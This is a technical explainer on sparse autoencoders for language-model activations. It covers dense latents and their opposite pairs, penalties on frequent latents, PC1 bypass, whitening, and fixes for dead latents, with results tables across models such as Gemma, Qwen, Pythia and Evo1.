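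Dense latents are few, but they make up a good part of the latents active on an average token. In the Gemma Scope SAE for the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, about 105 of the 16,384 latents are dense, based on counts from Sun and colleagues. Each fires on more than a tenth of tokens, so on average more than ten of them are active per token.

### Why they come in opposite pairs

A latent's value cannot be negative, so a single latent covers only half of a line. Let a be an activation's coordinate along a direction d, measured from the SAE's bias b. A latent with decoder direction d can add ad when a is positive, but it has no way to subtract when a is negative. A second latent with decoder direction −d can cover the other half:

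ad = max(a, 0)·d + max(−a, 0)·(−d)

At most one of the two latents is active on any token. If a is normally distributed around zero, each latent fires on half of all tokens when there is no threshold, and on 16% when the threshold is one standard deviation. An error in b makes one latent fire more often than the other. If b is one standard deviation away from the center of the data and there is no threshold, one latent fires on 84% of tokens and the other on 16%.

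A single latent is enough to represent a rare signal. If a direction represents mentions of one city, the coordinate along it stays at the same value on nearly all tokens and moves only one way from there. The bias reconstructs that usual value, and one latent reconstructs the deviations from it. Opposite pairs should therefore be common among dense latents and uncommon among sparse ones.

To test this, Sun and colleagues gave each latent i an antipodality score:

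sᵢ = max over j ≠ i of cos(wᵢ, wⱼ) · cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

Here w is a latent's encoder direction and d its decoder direction. If the best partner has cosines of −0.95 and −0.97, the score is 0.92. Two near-duplicates would also score highly, so Sun and colleagues checked the cosines and found that scores approach 1 only when both are close to −1. The score rises strongly with firing rate, and most dense latents score above 0.9, especially those that fire on more than 30% of tokens. The pattern also appears in TopK SAEs for GPT-2 and Gemma, so it does not depend on JumpReLU. An earlier workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, reports that the members of a pair never fire on the same token, as expected if each covers one half of the same line.

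It therefore makes sense to read a pair of latents as one signed number. Someone who looks only at one latent's top examples sees one end of the scale and may choose a name that fits only that end.

The pairs reflect how SAEs reconstruct their inputs more than how models are organized. Anthropic looked for such pairs among the dense features of a cross-layer transcoder and found none. A transcoder is a related network that predicts the outputs of a model's feed-forward blocks instead of rebuilding its own input. The two features with the most nearly opposite meanings, one for places where a sentence is unlikely to end and one for possible endings, had a cosine of only −0.14. Anthropic saw no reason to expect opposite pairs, because a transcoder's decoder directions represent effects, and opposite inputs need not have opposite effects.

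### Removing the dense subspace

If training produces dense latents whatever the data, they should come back when the directions they occupy are gone. Sun and colleagues tried this on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, its last layer. They trained a TopK SAE on a billion tokens of web text and found the subspace that its dense latents span. With an orthonormal basis of that subspace as the columns of a matrix Q, removing it replaces each activation x by

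x − QQᵀx

They then trained a new SAE on what remained. For comparison, they trained another after removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents. They ran the test with 16,384 latents and again with 32,768.

At both sizes, the SAE trained without the dense subspace had far fewer dense latents than the original, but the comparison SAE did not. Sun and colleagues also counted dense latents during training. The number leveled off within about 100,000 steps, so longer training does not remove them.

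This is good evidence against the simplest artifact theory, that SAE training produces dense latents whatever the activations contain. If that were true, the SAE could have formed them in the remaining directions, and it mostly did not. Something in a small subspace of the activations makes the SAE learn them.

The test is much weaker evidence of what that something is. The comparison matched the number of latents but not the variance they carry, and directions that are active on most tokens probably carry more. Removing equally many high-variance directions would be a stricter comparison. Some of the dense signal may also come from the offset. Sun and colleagues found that some dense latents in Gemma Scope SAEs have decoder directions close to the decoder bias. A plausible cause is that activation norms vary across tokens, so the component along the mean is larger than the bias on some tokens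 and smaller on others, and a pair of latents has to make up the difference. Such a pair would reflect a real property of the activations without representing any concept. Another possible cause is that latents absorb the mean early in training, before the bias has learned it.

The result also doesn't show that each dense latent is a unit the model uses. Suppose the model carries two independent signals, p and q, along perpendicular directions. An SAE could learn one latent for each signal, or two latents along the diagonals between them. This example ignores signs and opposite partners. If each signal is present on 1% of tokens, the direct latents average 0.02 active latents per token. The diagonal ones average about 0.04, because both must fire whenever either signal is present, so sparsity favors the direct latents. If both signals are present on every token, either choice has two active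 latents per token, and the loss is no lower for the model's own directions.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and the workshop paper contains direct evidence of it. Across random seeds, the dense subspace stayed much the same while the individual dense latents changed. Similarly, the way PC1 is reconstructed depends on the seed, but here the ambiguity arises because several signals are present at once.

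A dense latent might also reflect many sparse features rather than a single signal. If each feature overlaps slightly with one direction, together they could add up to a value that is rarely zero. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are noisy sums of this kind. Removing the subspace would make these latents disappear too, so the test cannot distinguish them from latents that represent a truly dense signal.

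The choice of layer also matters. In Gemma 2 2B, the share of dense latents is stable from layer 5 to layer 23, then rises in the last two layers, where the model prepares its output. Retraining at a middle layer would show whether the result holds for the dense latents there, which respond to different things.

### What dense latents respond to

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents of the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, each with about 16,000 latents, into six types. They used an automatic test for each, with cutoffs they chose for illustration:

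| Type | Test | Main layers | Tied to an outlier direction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component | cosine with PC1 above 0.75 | most of the model | yes |
| Unembedding nullspace | over 0.2 of encoder length in the 10 output directions with least effect | last | possibly, for some |
| Position | rank correlation above 0.4 with distance from a text boundary | early; context position throughout | no |
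| Context-binding | over 75% of steering flips in the intended direction | middle | no |
| Alphabet | at least 90 of the 100 most promoted or suppressed tokens share a first character | last | no |
| Meaningful-word | AUC above 0.75 for predicting firing from part of speech | early | no |

Only the *principal-component* type follows the dominant direction closely. Sun and colleagues found that one opposite pair typically covers most of PC1, while the other dense latents have little of their length even in the top five components, although these components hold much of the variance. At layer 12, changing the SAE's size or sparsity neither removed such latents nor added many. Sun and colleagues could not say what the pair represents. Delisle and Tan found two latents closely aligned with PC1 in their Gemma-2-2B SAEs, more than in any other model they studied. These may be a pair of the same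 kind.

The unembedding matrix turns the final activation into a score for each possible next token. Some directions in the activation have almost no effect on these scores but carry a substantial part of the activation's norm, and the *nullspace* type is named for them. Sun and colleagues set a cutoff of 0.2 for the fraction of a latent's length that lies in the ten directions with the least effect. In the layer 25 SAE, only 0.4% of latents passed, but three quarters of those were dense, and they made up 40% of all the dense latents. The cutoff is lenient, since a latent that just meets it has only 4% of its squared length in these ten directions. A random direction would have about 0.07 of its length there.

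Directions that barely affect the scores can still control the model's confidence. A large component in the nullspace makes the activation longer, so the RMSNorm step before the unembedding shrinks everything else. This flattens the predicted distribution. The combined activation of latents 13748 and 14325, an opposite pair, correlates strongly with the entropy of the model's predictions (a measure of how spread out they are). Removing this pair's direction lowered the entropy, and the effect was much weaker when Sun and colleagues held the normalization factor fixed. These experiments provide some of the best causal evidence for any dense latent. Other nullspace latents had almost no effect on entropy. Sun and colleagues speculate that these track attention sinks, which would connect them to massive activations, but they did not test this.

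The evidence for *position* latents is correlational. Sun and colleagues projected activations from 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens onto each dense latent's decoder direction and compared the result with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break and the start of the text. Groups of latents correlated clearly with each distance. One paragraph latent in layer 5 did not respond to line breaks that the researchers inserted just for formatting, so it seems to track real paragraph breaks. Position is useful on every token, for instance for predicting where a sentence will end, so it is unsurprising that these latents are dense. Sentence and paragraph latents are hard to tell apart, possibly because the SAE has mixed the two signals.

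*Meaningful-word* latents fire mostly on content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) or mostly on other words. The AUC in the table is the average of the share of content words and the share of other words that the latent's firing classifies correctly. A value of 0.5 is chance, and many dense latents in early layers reach about 0.8. Anthropic's transcoder has similar features. Anthropic found plausible interpretations for six of the ten densest, many of them related to grammar or tokenization, such as content words, line breaks and commas. The transcoder has 30 million features, more than enough to split these broad ones into narrower ones, so Anthropic took their persistence as a hint that all ten have some interpretable role.

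*Alphabet* latents raise or lower the scores of tokens that begin with a particular letter. Latent 15287 in layer 25 fires on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R. Sun and colleagues found 114 alphabet latents, but only 21 meet the 10% cutoff for dense latents. Others cover longer prefixes, such as "br", and fire on fewer than 1% of tokens, so the cutoff separates latents that have the same function at different levels of detail.

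The *context-binding* type is the most speculative. These latents stay active over long stretches of text, and what they seem to mean changes from one text to the next. A pair in layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model uses such directions as slots for whichever topic is current. To test this, they steered the model toward each member of a pair and had a language model judge which earlier passages the continuation resembled. For one layer 13 pair, 81.5% of the judgments that changed did so in the intended direction, compared with about half for random changes.

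When the judge instead saw example passages from other texts, it could not decide in 53–80% of cases, compared with 2–5% for passages from the same text. This is weaker support than it looks, because a continuation about a casino will rarely resemble passages about healthcare, whatever the latent represents. Sun and colleagues accept that these latents might represent a general property that is hard to put into words.

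All six types together account for less than half of the dense latents, so the taxonomy cannot settle the dispute for the rest.

### Penalizing frequent latents

In a 2025 research update from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues treated dense latents as a likely defect and traced them to the sparsity penalty. If fᵢ is the share of tokens on which latent i fires, L0 is the sum of the fᵢ. One latent that fires on half of all tokens adds as much to L0 as fifty that each fire on 1%. A penalty on L0 therefore does not specifically discourage dense latents, and they form wherever they reduce the reconstruction error enough. The same is true of TopK, which also controls only the total.

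Their remedy for JumpReLU SAEs adds a term that grows with the square of the firing rate. Up to constants, the penalty is

λ Σᵢ fᵢ(1 + fᵢ/f₀)

where λ sets its overall strength and f₀ is the rate at which the added term becomes as large as the ordinary one. With f₀ at 10%, a latent that fires on 1% of tokens costs only a tenth more than before, while one that fires on 50% costs six times as much. Smith and colleagues kept the ordinary term because a purely quadratic penalty also changes the lower end of the distribution and pushes all latents toward similar firing rates.

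They trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. The new penalty removed most high-frequency latents and left the rest of the distribution nearly unchanged. At the same L0, reconstruction was slightly worse than with the ordinary JumpReLU penalty but still compared well with TopK and Gated SAEs.

Smith and colleagues tested whether the latents had become easier to understand by having a language model describe each one and then use the description to predict how strongly the latent would fire on new text. Besides taking a plain average of the scores, they weighted each latent by its firing rate, because an SAE could get a high average with thousands of latents for particular word pairs and a small set of dense, unreadable latents that represent everything else. On the weighted measure, SAEs trained with the new penalty tended to score higher than those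 trained with the ordinary one, although Gated SAEs did best at low L0. In all the SAEs, scores fell as firing rates rose, which is the main evidence for regarding dense latents as a problem. But even the SAEs trained with the new penalty kept some latents that were both frequent and interpretable.

The penalty can also reward the wrong solution. With f₀ at 10%, splitting a latent that fires on 50% of tokens into ten that fire on 5% each leaves L0 unchanged but cuts the penalty from 3λ to 0.75λ. If the original latent tracked a real dense signal, the SAE would now represent that signal in ten arbitrary pieces. Smith and colleagues list this risk. A commenter on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the part of the update that describes the penalty, objected that frequent latents might be axes of a dense subspace. Splitting them, the commenter argued, could raise interpretability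 scores while moving the SAE further from the model's own features. A team member agreed that something like this was quite plausible and presented the penalty as an idea for others to try.

The small increase in reconstruction error doesn't settle the question, because splitting the dense latents would also increase it only slightly. One could test for splitting by projecting both SAEs' outputs onto the subspace of the original dense latents. If the penalized SAE reconstructs that part equally well but with many more latents, it has only split the signal. Until someone shows otherwise, the penalty is reasonable for users who want readable latents but risky for those who want to know what the model represents.

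### Dense latents and latents for rare huge tokens

Latents that reconstruct PC1 only on tokens with huge activations are a separate problem, because they fire too rarely to count as dense. In Llama-3.1-8B, Delisle and Tan found 62 such latents that fire almost only on the BOS token. Texts in one of their samples averaged about 78 tokens, so a latent that fires only on BOS would fire on about 1.3% of tokens.

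Their counts for three other models allow a rough estimate of how often latents partly aligned with PC1 (squared cosine of at least 0.01) fire overall:

| Model | Partly aligned latents | Active on a huge token | Active on an ordinary token | Average firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67 | 63 | 2.9 | 6% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 68 | 63 | 1.3 | 4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 106 | 63 | 26.9 | 26% |

In GPT-2 and Pythia, the typical aligned latent fires on well under 10% of tokens, the cutoff for dense latents. In Qwen, the aligned and dense groups overlap, and many of the latents that reconstruct the spike must also be dense. This is likely because Qwen's ordinary tokens have a large offset along PC1 after mean subtraction, and latents have to represent whatever part of it the bias has not learned.

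Recomputing each latent's firing rate without tokens whose norm is more than ten times the median separates the two kinds. The rate of a dense latent barely changes, while that of a latent for high-norm tokens falls to nearly zero. This distinction matters when filtering latents before an analysis, because dropping every latent that fires on more than 10% of tokens would probably leave most of GPT-2's PC1 latents in place, and dropping the pair that tracks PC1 would leave almost all of Gemma's dense latents.

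## Removing the dominant direction or whitening the activations

Excluding PC1-aligned latents from a ranking doesn't change the SAE. When a token's activation has a very large norm, the SAE still uses nearly all its active latents to reconstruct one number, the activation's component along PC1. PC1 bypass and whitening change the training data instead. Bypass removes the dominant direction, while whitening keeps every direction but makes their variances more equal.

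### Training without PC1

Delisle and Tan carry out the bypass in five steps:

1. Compute the mean μ of the training activations.
2. Subtract μ and find v, the direction of length one along which the result varies most. This is the first eigenvector of the covariance matrix, which they estimated from 50,000 activations.
3. For each token, compute the coefficient a = v·(x − μ) and remove that part, which leaves r = x − μ − av.
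4. Train an ordinary SAE to reconstruct r.
5. At inference, add the removed parts back: x̂ = μ + av + SAE(r).

The language model still receives its spike because *a* comes directly from the real activation. The total FVU of a bypass SAE is almost exactly (1 − w₁) times its content FVU, so only content FVU is informative about the latents.

The table compares standard TopK SAEs with bypass SAEs. Both have 64 active latents per token, and the bypass SAE also stores a.

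| Model | Top 50 shared: standard → bypass | Content FVU: standard → bypass | Splice cost: standard → bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6% → 99.5% | 0.330 → 0.218 | 0.115 → 0.065 |
| GPT-2 | 5.5% → 73% | 0.141 → 0.137 | 0.081 → 0.074 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5% → 94.5% | 0.255 → 0.243 | 0.089 → 0.086 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 6% → 92% | 0.227 → 0.223 | 0.108 → 0.097 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4% → 95.5% | 0.284 → 0.278 | 0.238 → 0.213 |
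| Pythia-160M | 13% → 83% | 0.149 → 0.147 | 0.159 → 0.147 |
| Pythia-70M | 47.5% → 81% | 0.113 → 0.112 | 0.176 → 0.175 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 87% → 93.5% | 0.208 → 0.206 | 0.089 → 0.084 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 92% → 94.5% | 0.217 → 0.215 | 0.080 → 0.078 |

The important latents become reproducible in every affected model, but reconstruction improves much more in Qwen than in the others. In Qwen, content FVU falls by 33.9% and splice cost by 44%. In the other models, content FVU falls by 0.8 to 4.9% and splice cost by 0.6 to 11%.

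Most of the gain does not come from the extra coefficient. When Delisle and Tan cut the bypass SAE to 63 active latents, so that both kinds of SAE stored 64 numbers per token, it kept 99.4% of the improvement in content FVU on Qwen and between 68 and 80% on the other three models they tested (Gemma-2-2B, GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B).

On huge tokens, bypass frees the latents that had reconstructed PC1 to represent other directions. The error outside PC1 on those tokens falls by 57% in GPT-2 and 88% in Qwen. On ordinary tokens, it falls by 2% in GPT-2 and 15% in Qwen. Bypass also raises the number of Qwen latents that fire on at least about one token in a thousand from 5,098 to 7,638, out of 14,336. It removes both Qwen's spike and the offset that its ordinary tokens have along PC1 after mean subtraction, so part of Qwen's gain may come from better centering, which the geometric median could also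 provide.

Removing PC1 alone is enough in Pythia-160M. It raised top-50 sharing from 4% to 86%, while removing 2 to 50 components gave 74% to 90%. Bypass is unnecessary where PC1 is weak. At the final layer of Pythia-1.4B, for example, it lowered sharing slightly, from 96% to 92%.

Delisle and Tan also applied bypass to crosscoders, SAE variants that jointly encode and reconstruct two sets of activations, such as those from two layers. Removing PC1 from each input raised top-50 sharing from 3–4% to 83–93%. Scaling the two inputs separately did not help. In the image model DINOv2, bypass lowered content FVU only from 0.343 to 0.333, and the share of all latents that recur fell from 29% to 17%. The standard SAE's share may have been higher partly because latents with a large PC1 component in common match one another easily.

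If reproducibility is the only goal, excluding aligned latents from the ranking or adding a small magnitude penalty to the TopK loss is a simpler alternative to bypass. On GPT-2 with a penalty of β = 0.3, adding bypass made no difference to top-50 sharing, though it lowered content FVU slightly, from 0.1387 to 0.1366.

### What bypass leaves unexplained

Delisle and Tan tested whether the important latents are easier to describe after bypass. For the results in the table, Qwen2.5-32B wrote a description of each latent from example texts, and a Mistral model used the description to predict where the latent would fire. The scores are average AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

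| Model | Top 100: standard → bypass | Random 100: standard → bypass |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.470 → 0.727 | 0.753 → 0.757 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.551 → 0.732 | 0.773 → 0.755 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.521 → 0.722 | 0.789 → 0.818 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.835 → 0.742 | 0.819 → 0.805 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.800 → 0.760 | 0.832 → 0.806 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.761 → 0.768 | 0.833 → 0.801 |

Random latents score about the same with and without bypass, so the gains in the first three models come mainly from a change in which latents rank highest. The scores also fell in Llama and Gemma-2-2B when the two language models swapped roles, although Gemma's drop was within the margin of error in that test. Llama's high standard score is probably misleading because many of its top latents fire almost only on the BOS marker, which is easy to describe and predict.

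Sparse probing trains a simple classifier on a few latents. With 20 latents, average accuracy over four text-classification tasks changed by less than one percentage point in every model. This is unsurprising, because PC1 contains almost nothing relevant to these tasks. A classifier using only PC1 scored 38 to 40%, close to chance, and removing PC1 from the full activation changed accuracy by less than 0.2 points. Bypass also did not consistently outperform excluding aligned latents from the ranking in the subject–verb editing test. Success rates were 7.1% against 9.0% in GPT-2, 37.5% against 31.9% in Pythia-1.4B, and 2.0% against 4.2% in Qwen.

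A bypass SAE cannot explain anything the model stores along PC1. In Pythia-1.4B this is probably a small loss, because the coefficient a correlates almost perfectly with the activation's norm (above 0.999). In Llama, removing PC1 makes the activation a much worse predictor of how surprising the next token is (R² falls from 0.55 to 0.19). The drop may only reflect position, since PC1 marks the BOS token and the first word after it is hard to guess.

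Qwen is less clear. Fixing its PC1 coefficient, *a*, at the average for each position still damaged the model, so *a* must carry something that varies between texts. In Gemma 2 2B, bypass would also remove most of what the dense pair aligned with PC1 represents, and nobody has yet interpreted that pair. Anyone who traces circuits with a bypass SAE should therefore keep *a* as a separate node in the graph.

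### Whitening

Whitening treats all principal components the same way. Let v₁, …, v_d be the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix and λ₁, …, λ_d the variances along them.

1. Subtract μ and estimate the vⱼ and λⱼ from a sample of activations.
2. Divide each component by its regularized standard deviation: yⱼ = vⱼ·(x − μ) / √(λⱼ + ε).
3. Train the SAE on y, which gives a reconstruction ŷ.
4. Invert the scaling: x̂ = μ + Σⱼ √(λⱼ + ε) ŷⱼ vⱼ.

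The small constant ε prevents components with almost no variance from growing without limit. Delisle and Tan set it to 10⁻⁴λ₁, so the result depends heavily on how dominant PC1 is. After step 2, component j has variance λⱼ/(λⱼ + ε). In Qwen, the average component outside PC1 starts with a variance of about ε/300 and ends up at about 0.003, far from 1. Whitening therefore reduces PC1's share of Qwen's variance from 99.9% to roughly 10% and leaves most other components in nearly their original proportions, much as a partial bypass would. In GPT-2, the average component ends up at about 0.3, so whitening equalizes the components more.

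The training loss can use either scale. If eⱼ is the error along component j in original units, the loss on whitened data is

Σⱼ eⱼ² / (λⱼ + ε)

which gives an error in a low-variance direction far more weight than usual. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, instead invert the whitening before they compute the loss, so the loss is the ordinary squared error. Whitening then affects only the encoder's input and the selection of latents. In whitened units, a latent for a low-variance direction can compete for a place among the top k on nearly equal terms with one for PC1.

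### Preprocessing methods side by side

Delisle and Tan trained SAEs with each kind of preprocessing on the same data, using three seeds per setting. Each cell gives content FVU on all tokens, followed by the language model's loss with the reconstructions spliced in.

| Preprocessing | Numbers per token | GPT-2 | Pythia-1.4B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean subtraction only | 64 | 0.137; 4.114 | 0.221; 3.196 | 0.323; 2.505 | 0.198; 3.042 |
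| PC1 bypass | 63 + 1 | 0.134; 4.116 | 0.219; 3.184 | 0.202; 2.465 | 0.195; 3.036 |
| Unit norm | 64 + 1 | 0.138; 4.129 | 0.222; 3.193 | not reported | not reported |
| Coordinate average removed, then unit norm | 64 + 2 | 0.138; 4.129 | 0.222; 3.201 | 0.474; 2.656 | 0.195; 3.038 |
| Training without high-norm tokens | 64 | 76.9; 5.320 | 1.85; 3.504 | 253; 2.866 | 24.3; 3.769 |
| Whitening | 64 | 0.134; 4.136 | 0.218; 3.202 | 0.196; 2.465 | 0.200; 3.041 |

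Bypass is the only method that lowers content FVU in all four models. In GPT-2, though, a bypass SAE gives no better loss than a standard SAE at the same budget.

Per-token normalization gives no consistent gain and does badly on Qwen. A small relative error on a token with a very large activation norm adds little to the SAE's training loss, but the error becomes very large once the output returns to the original scale. This probably explains Qwen's content FVU of 0.474.

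Whitening reconstructs activations outside PC1 about as well as bypass does, except in Gemma. In Qwen it lowers content FVU by 39.4%, against 37.6% for bypass, but raises total FVU to 2.4 times the standard value. Judging from the two scores and PC1's share of the variance, about three quarters of that total error must lie along PC1. This would be expected if the training loss used whitened units, where errors along PC1 count for little. Qwen's loss is the same with whitening as with bypass, so the extra error does no visible harm. Ranking the three SAEs by total FVU would put the whitened one last, although it reconstructs the activation outside PC1 best.

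The SAEs trained without high-norm tokens fail on those tokens, as one would expect. On tokens below ten times the median norm, they do as well as the others in three of the four models:

| Content FVU on ordinary tokens | GPT-2 | Pythia-1.4B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean subtraction only | 0.136 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.198 |
| PC1 bypass | 0.134 | 0.227 | 0.236 | 0.196 |
| Training without high-norm tokens | 0.134 | 0.228 | 0.343 | 0.195 |
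| Whitening | 0.134 | 0.227 | 0.228 | 0.200 |

For someone who leaves huge tokens untouched at inference, filtering is therefore nearly as good as bypass in GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma, and simpler.

Qwen's poor result may come from computing the mean before filtering out the tokens with huge norms. The filter measured each token's norm after subtracting that mean. If the SAE then trained on activations centered on the same mean, the remaining tokens shared an offset with a γ of about 4.4, large enough to leave most latents dead at the start of training. Recomputing the mean after filtering would test this explanation.

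### Whitening and the SAEBench metrics

Sarawatula and Klindt compared SAEs with and without whitening on SAEBench. They trained ReLU and TopK SAEs on 500 million tokens from middle layers of Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents and at several sparsity levels. The table gives averages over both models and all settings.

| Metric (higher is better) | ReLU: plain → whitened | TopK: plain → whitened |
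|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.813 → 0.772 | 0.837 → 0.794 |
| Model performance preserved | 0.980 → 0.954 | 0.990 → 0.968 |
| Probing accuracy, best single latent | 0.757 → 0.812 | 0.754 → 0.809 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.176 → 0.271 | 0.311 → 0.304 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.021 → 0.098 | 0.141 → 0.152 |

Spurious correlation removal tests whether switching off a few latents stops a classifier from relying on an irrelevant attribute, such as a person's gender when predicting their profession. Targeted probe perturbation tests whether switching off the latents for one class harms the classifier for that class without harming the others.

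Whitening raises probing accuracy by about 7% for both ReLU and TopK SAEs. The other two interpretability metrics, targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal, improve only with ReLU. The paper reports a 372% improvement in targeted probe perturbation, but the whitened ReLU SAEs still score below the unwhitened TopK SAEs on both metrics. The ReLU comparison also uses the same L1 coefficients before and after whitening, which may not give equal sparsity because whitening changes the scale of the latents. In the TopK comparison, which avoids this problem, only the probing gain is statistically significant.

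Sarawatula and Klindt explain the benefit of whitening with a two-dimensional simulation. They mixed two sparse signals through a random matrix and tried every pair of directions on a fine grid. The sparsest pair matched the true pair only after whitening. This is a familiar result for independent signals, because whitening makes their directions perpendicular, but it holds only when there are no more signals than coordinates. SAEs are meant for models with more features than coordinates, where the directions can't all be perpendicular, so the simulation is weak evidence about SAEs.

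The probing gain probably comes from rescaling the smaller components, since removing PC1 alone hardly changed probing accuracy in Delisle and Tan's tests. They used different tasks and layers, though, so the comparison is indirect. Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that reconstruction gets worse because some low-variance directions are mostly noise, and whitening causes the SAE to use latents on them.

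### Latents that die because variance is concentrated

Whitening is also useful in models where centering leaves many latents dead. In Evo1, the DNA model in which 4 of 4,096 components hold 99% of the variance, Simon and colleagues found 96% of latents dead at initialization. Centering brought this down to 73%, and about 58% were still dead after training. All the latents that remained dead after centering were dead because of TopK, not ReLU.

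To see why, suppose all the variance lies along one direction v. After centering, latent i has the pre-activation (wᵢ·v)a, where a is the token's position along v. The k latents with the highest wᵢ·v activate whenever a is positive, and the k with the lowest activate whenever a is negative. With k = 64 and 8,192 latents, only 128 latents can ever activate, and 98.4% are dead. When several directions have high variance, more combinations of latents can activate, which is why Evo1 does somewhat better.

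More generally, the variance of a latent's pre-activation is

Σⱼ λⱼ (wᵢ·vⱼ)²

so a latent that happens to align with the leading components varies much more than the rest. In Evo1, the live latents had 2.9 times the median variance of the dead ones. Variance alone doesn't settle which latents die, however. A latent with moderate variance can still lose every time if it rises and falls together with a stronger one.

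GPT-2 has almost no dead latents of this kind despite its dominant PC1, because that direction matters only on the few tokens with huge activations, while many directions matter on the rest.

Whitening brought the share of latents dead at initialization to zero in every model that Simon and colleagues tested. Partial whitening was enough for Evo1. Replacing each variance λⱼ with λⱼ^(1−α) eliminated the dead latents at an α of about 0.6, which reduces a 1,000-fold difference in variance to about 16-fold. Z-scoring, which works on one coordinate at a time, reduced the share of dead latents only from 73% to 49%.

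Whitening can make the training objective very different. If the loss is computed in fully whitened units, the four leading components of Evo1 fall from 99% of the total variance to 0.1%, and the SAE mostly learns to reconstruct what used to be the last 1%. Simon and colleagues note that the high-variance directions may contain more of the structure worth studying. Inverting the whitening before computing the loss, as Sarawatula and Klindt do, would keep the original weighting and give the same live latents at the start of training, but neither paper tests this on Evo1. Bypassing all four components would also remove the imbalance, but leave 99% of the variance unanalyzed.

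### Starting latents in the active subspace

Active Subspace Initialization, introduced in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, changes the SAE's starting weights and leaves the data and the loss alone. The developer computes the leading m principal components of the centered activations, puts them in the columns of a matrix V, and projects randomly initialized decoder directions onto them:

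D ← VVᵀD, W = Dᵀ

Each latent then starts in directions where the data varies. Projecting onto a random subspace of the same size made training worse, so the choice of directions matters.

Active Subspace Initialization was designed for the outputs of attention blocks, which vary in fewer directions than the residual stream. On Llama-3.1-8B, with 32,768 latents and 50 active per token, ordinary TopK training left about 16,100 latents dead, AuxK left 55, and Active Subspace Initialization left 4. Active Subspace Initialization also had the lowest reconstruction error. With a million latents, initialization alone left many dead. Combining it with SparseAdam, an optimizer that leaves a latent's momentum unchanged while the latent is inactive, cut the share of dead latents from 87% to below 1%. In a blinded rating of sampled latents, the method made no clear difference to their consistency.

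The method has limits even on attention outputs. At layer 7 of Llama, it left 5,308 latents dead, compared with 98 for AuxK, although its reconstruction was still better. It also gave little benefit when training started with many active latents and gradually reduced their number, because the latents drifted out of the subspace. The gain was minimal on Llama's residual stream.

Evo1's activations are too concentrated in a few components for this method. The default m is 768, and values from 256 to 2,048 worked on Llama's attention outputs. Values in this range keep Evo1's dominant components together with hundreds of weak ones, so the competition stays as unequal as before. Simon and colleagues got low death rates on Evo1 only with m = 1 or 2, which puts every latent on a single line or plane.

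### Choosing by effective rank

Simon and colleagues use effective rank to decide whether centering is enough. With pⱼ as component j's share of the variance after scaling tokens to a common norm,

effective rank = exp(−Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ)

If r components share the variance equally, the effective rank is r. Evo1's is about 3. Their rule is to consider whitening when the effective rank is below about 2% of the number of coordinates. The table shows the layer of each model where centering worked least well:

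| Model and layer | Effective rank, % of coordinates | Dead at start, uncentered | Dead at start, centered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo1, layer 14 | 0.07 | 95.9% | 73.0% |
| DINOv3-7B, layer 1 | 0.12 | 74.6% | 23.5% |
| ESM2-3B, layer 1 | 1.22 | 98.1% | 25.7% |
| DINOv2-L, layer 1 | 1.30 | 55.8% | 2.3% |
| ESM3, layer 1 | 1.44 | 98.9% | 20.8% |
| ProGen2-base, layer 1 | 1.44 | 59.5% | 22.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, layer 4 | 1.80 | 61.4% | 0.0% |
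| ProGen2-Large, layer 1 | 1.85 | 51.0% | 0.5% |
| AlphaFold3 | 8.13 | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 45.53 | 32.7% | 0.0% |

When the effective rank was above 2%, centering left at most 1% of latents dead in every model. The rule is less reliable below 2%, because centering was also nearly sufficient in three of the eight models in that range. In the early layers of DINOv3-7B, ESM2-3B, ESM3 and ProGen2-base, 20 to 26% of latents started dead despite centering, but they are easier to revive during training than Evo1's. A low effective rank is therefore a reason to check further before whitening.

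Active Subspace Initialization suits milder cases, where variance is uneven but still spread over hundreds of components. Its paper reports effective ranks of about 60% for attention outputs, but the 2% rule doesn't apply to these figures because they are computed from standard deviations instead of variances, which gives higher values for the same data. Counting dead latents in a centered, untrained SAE is a more direct test than effective rank, and it requires only a sample of activations.
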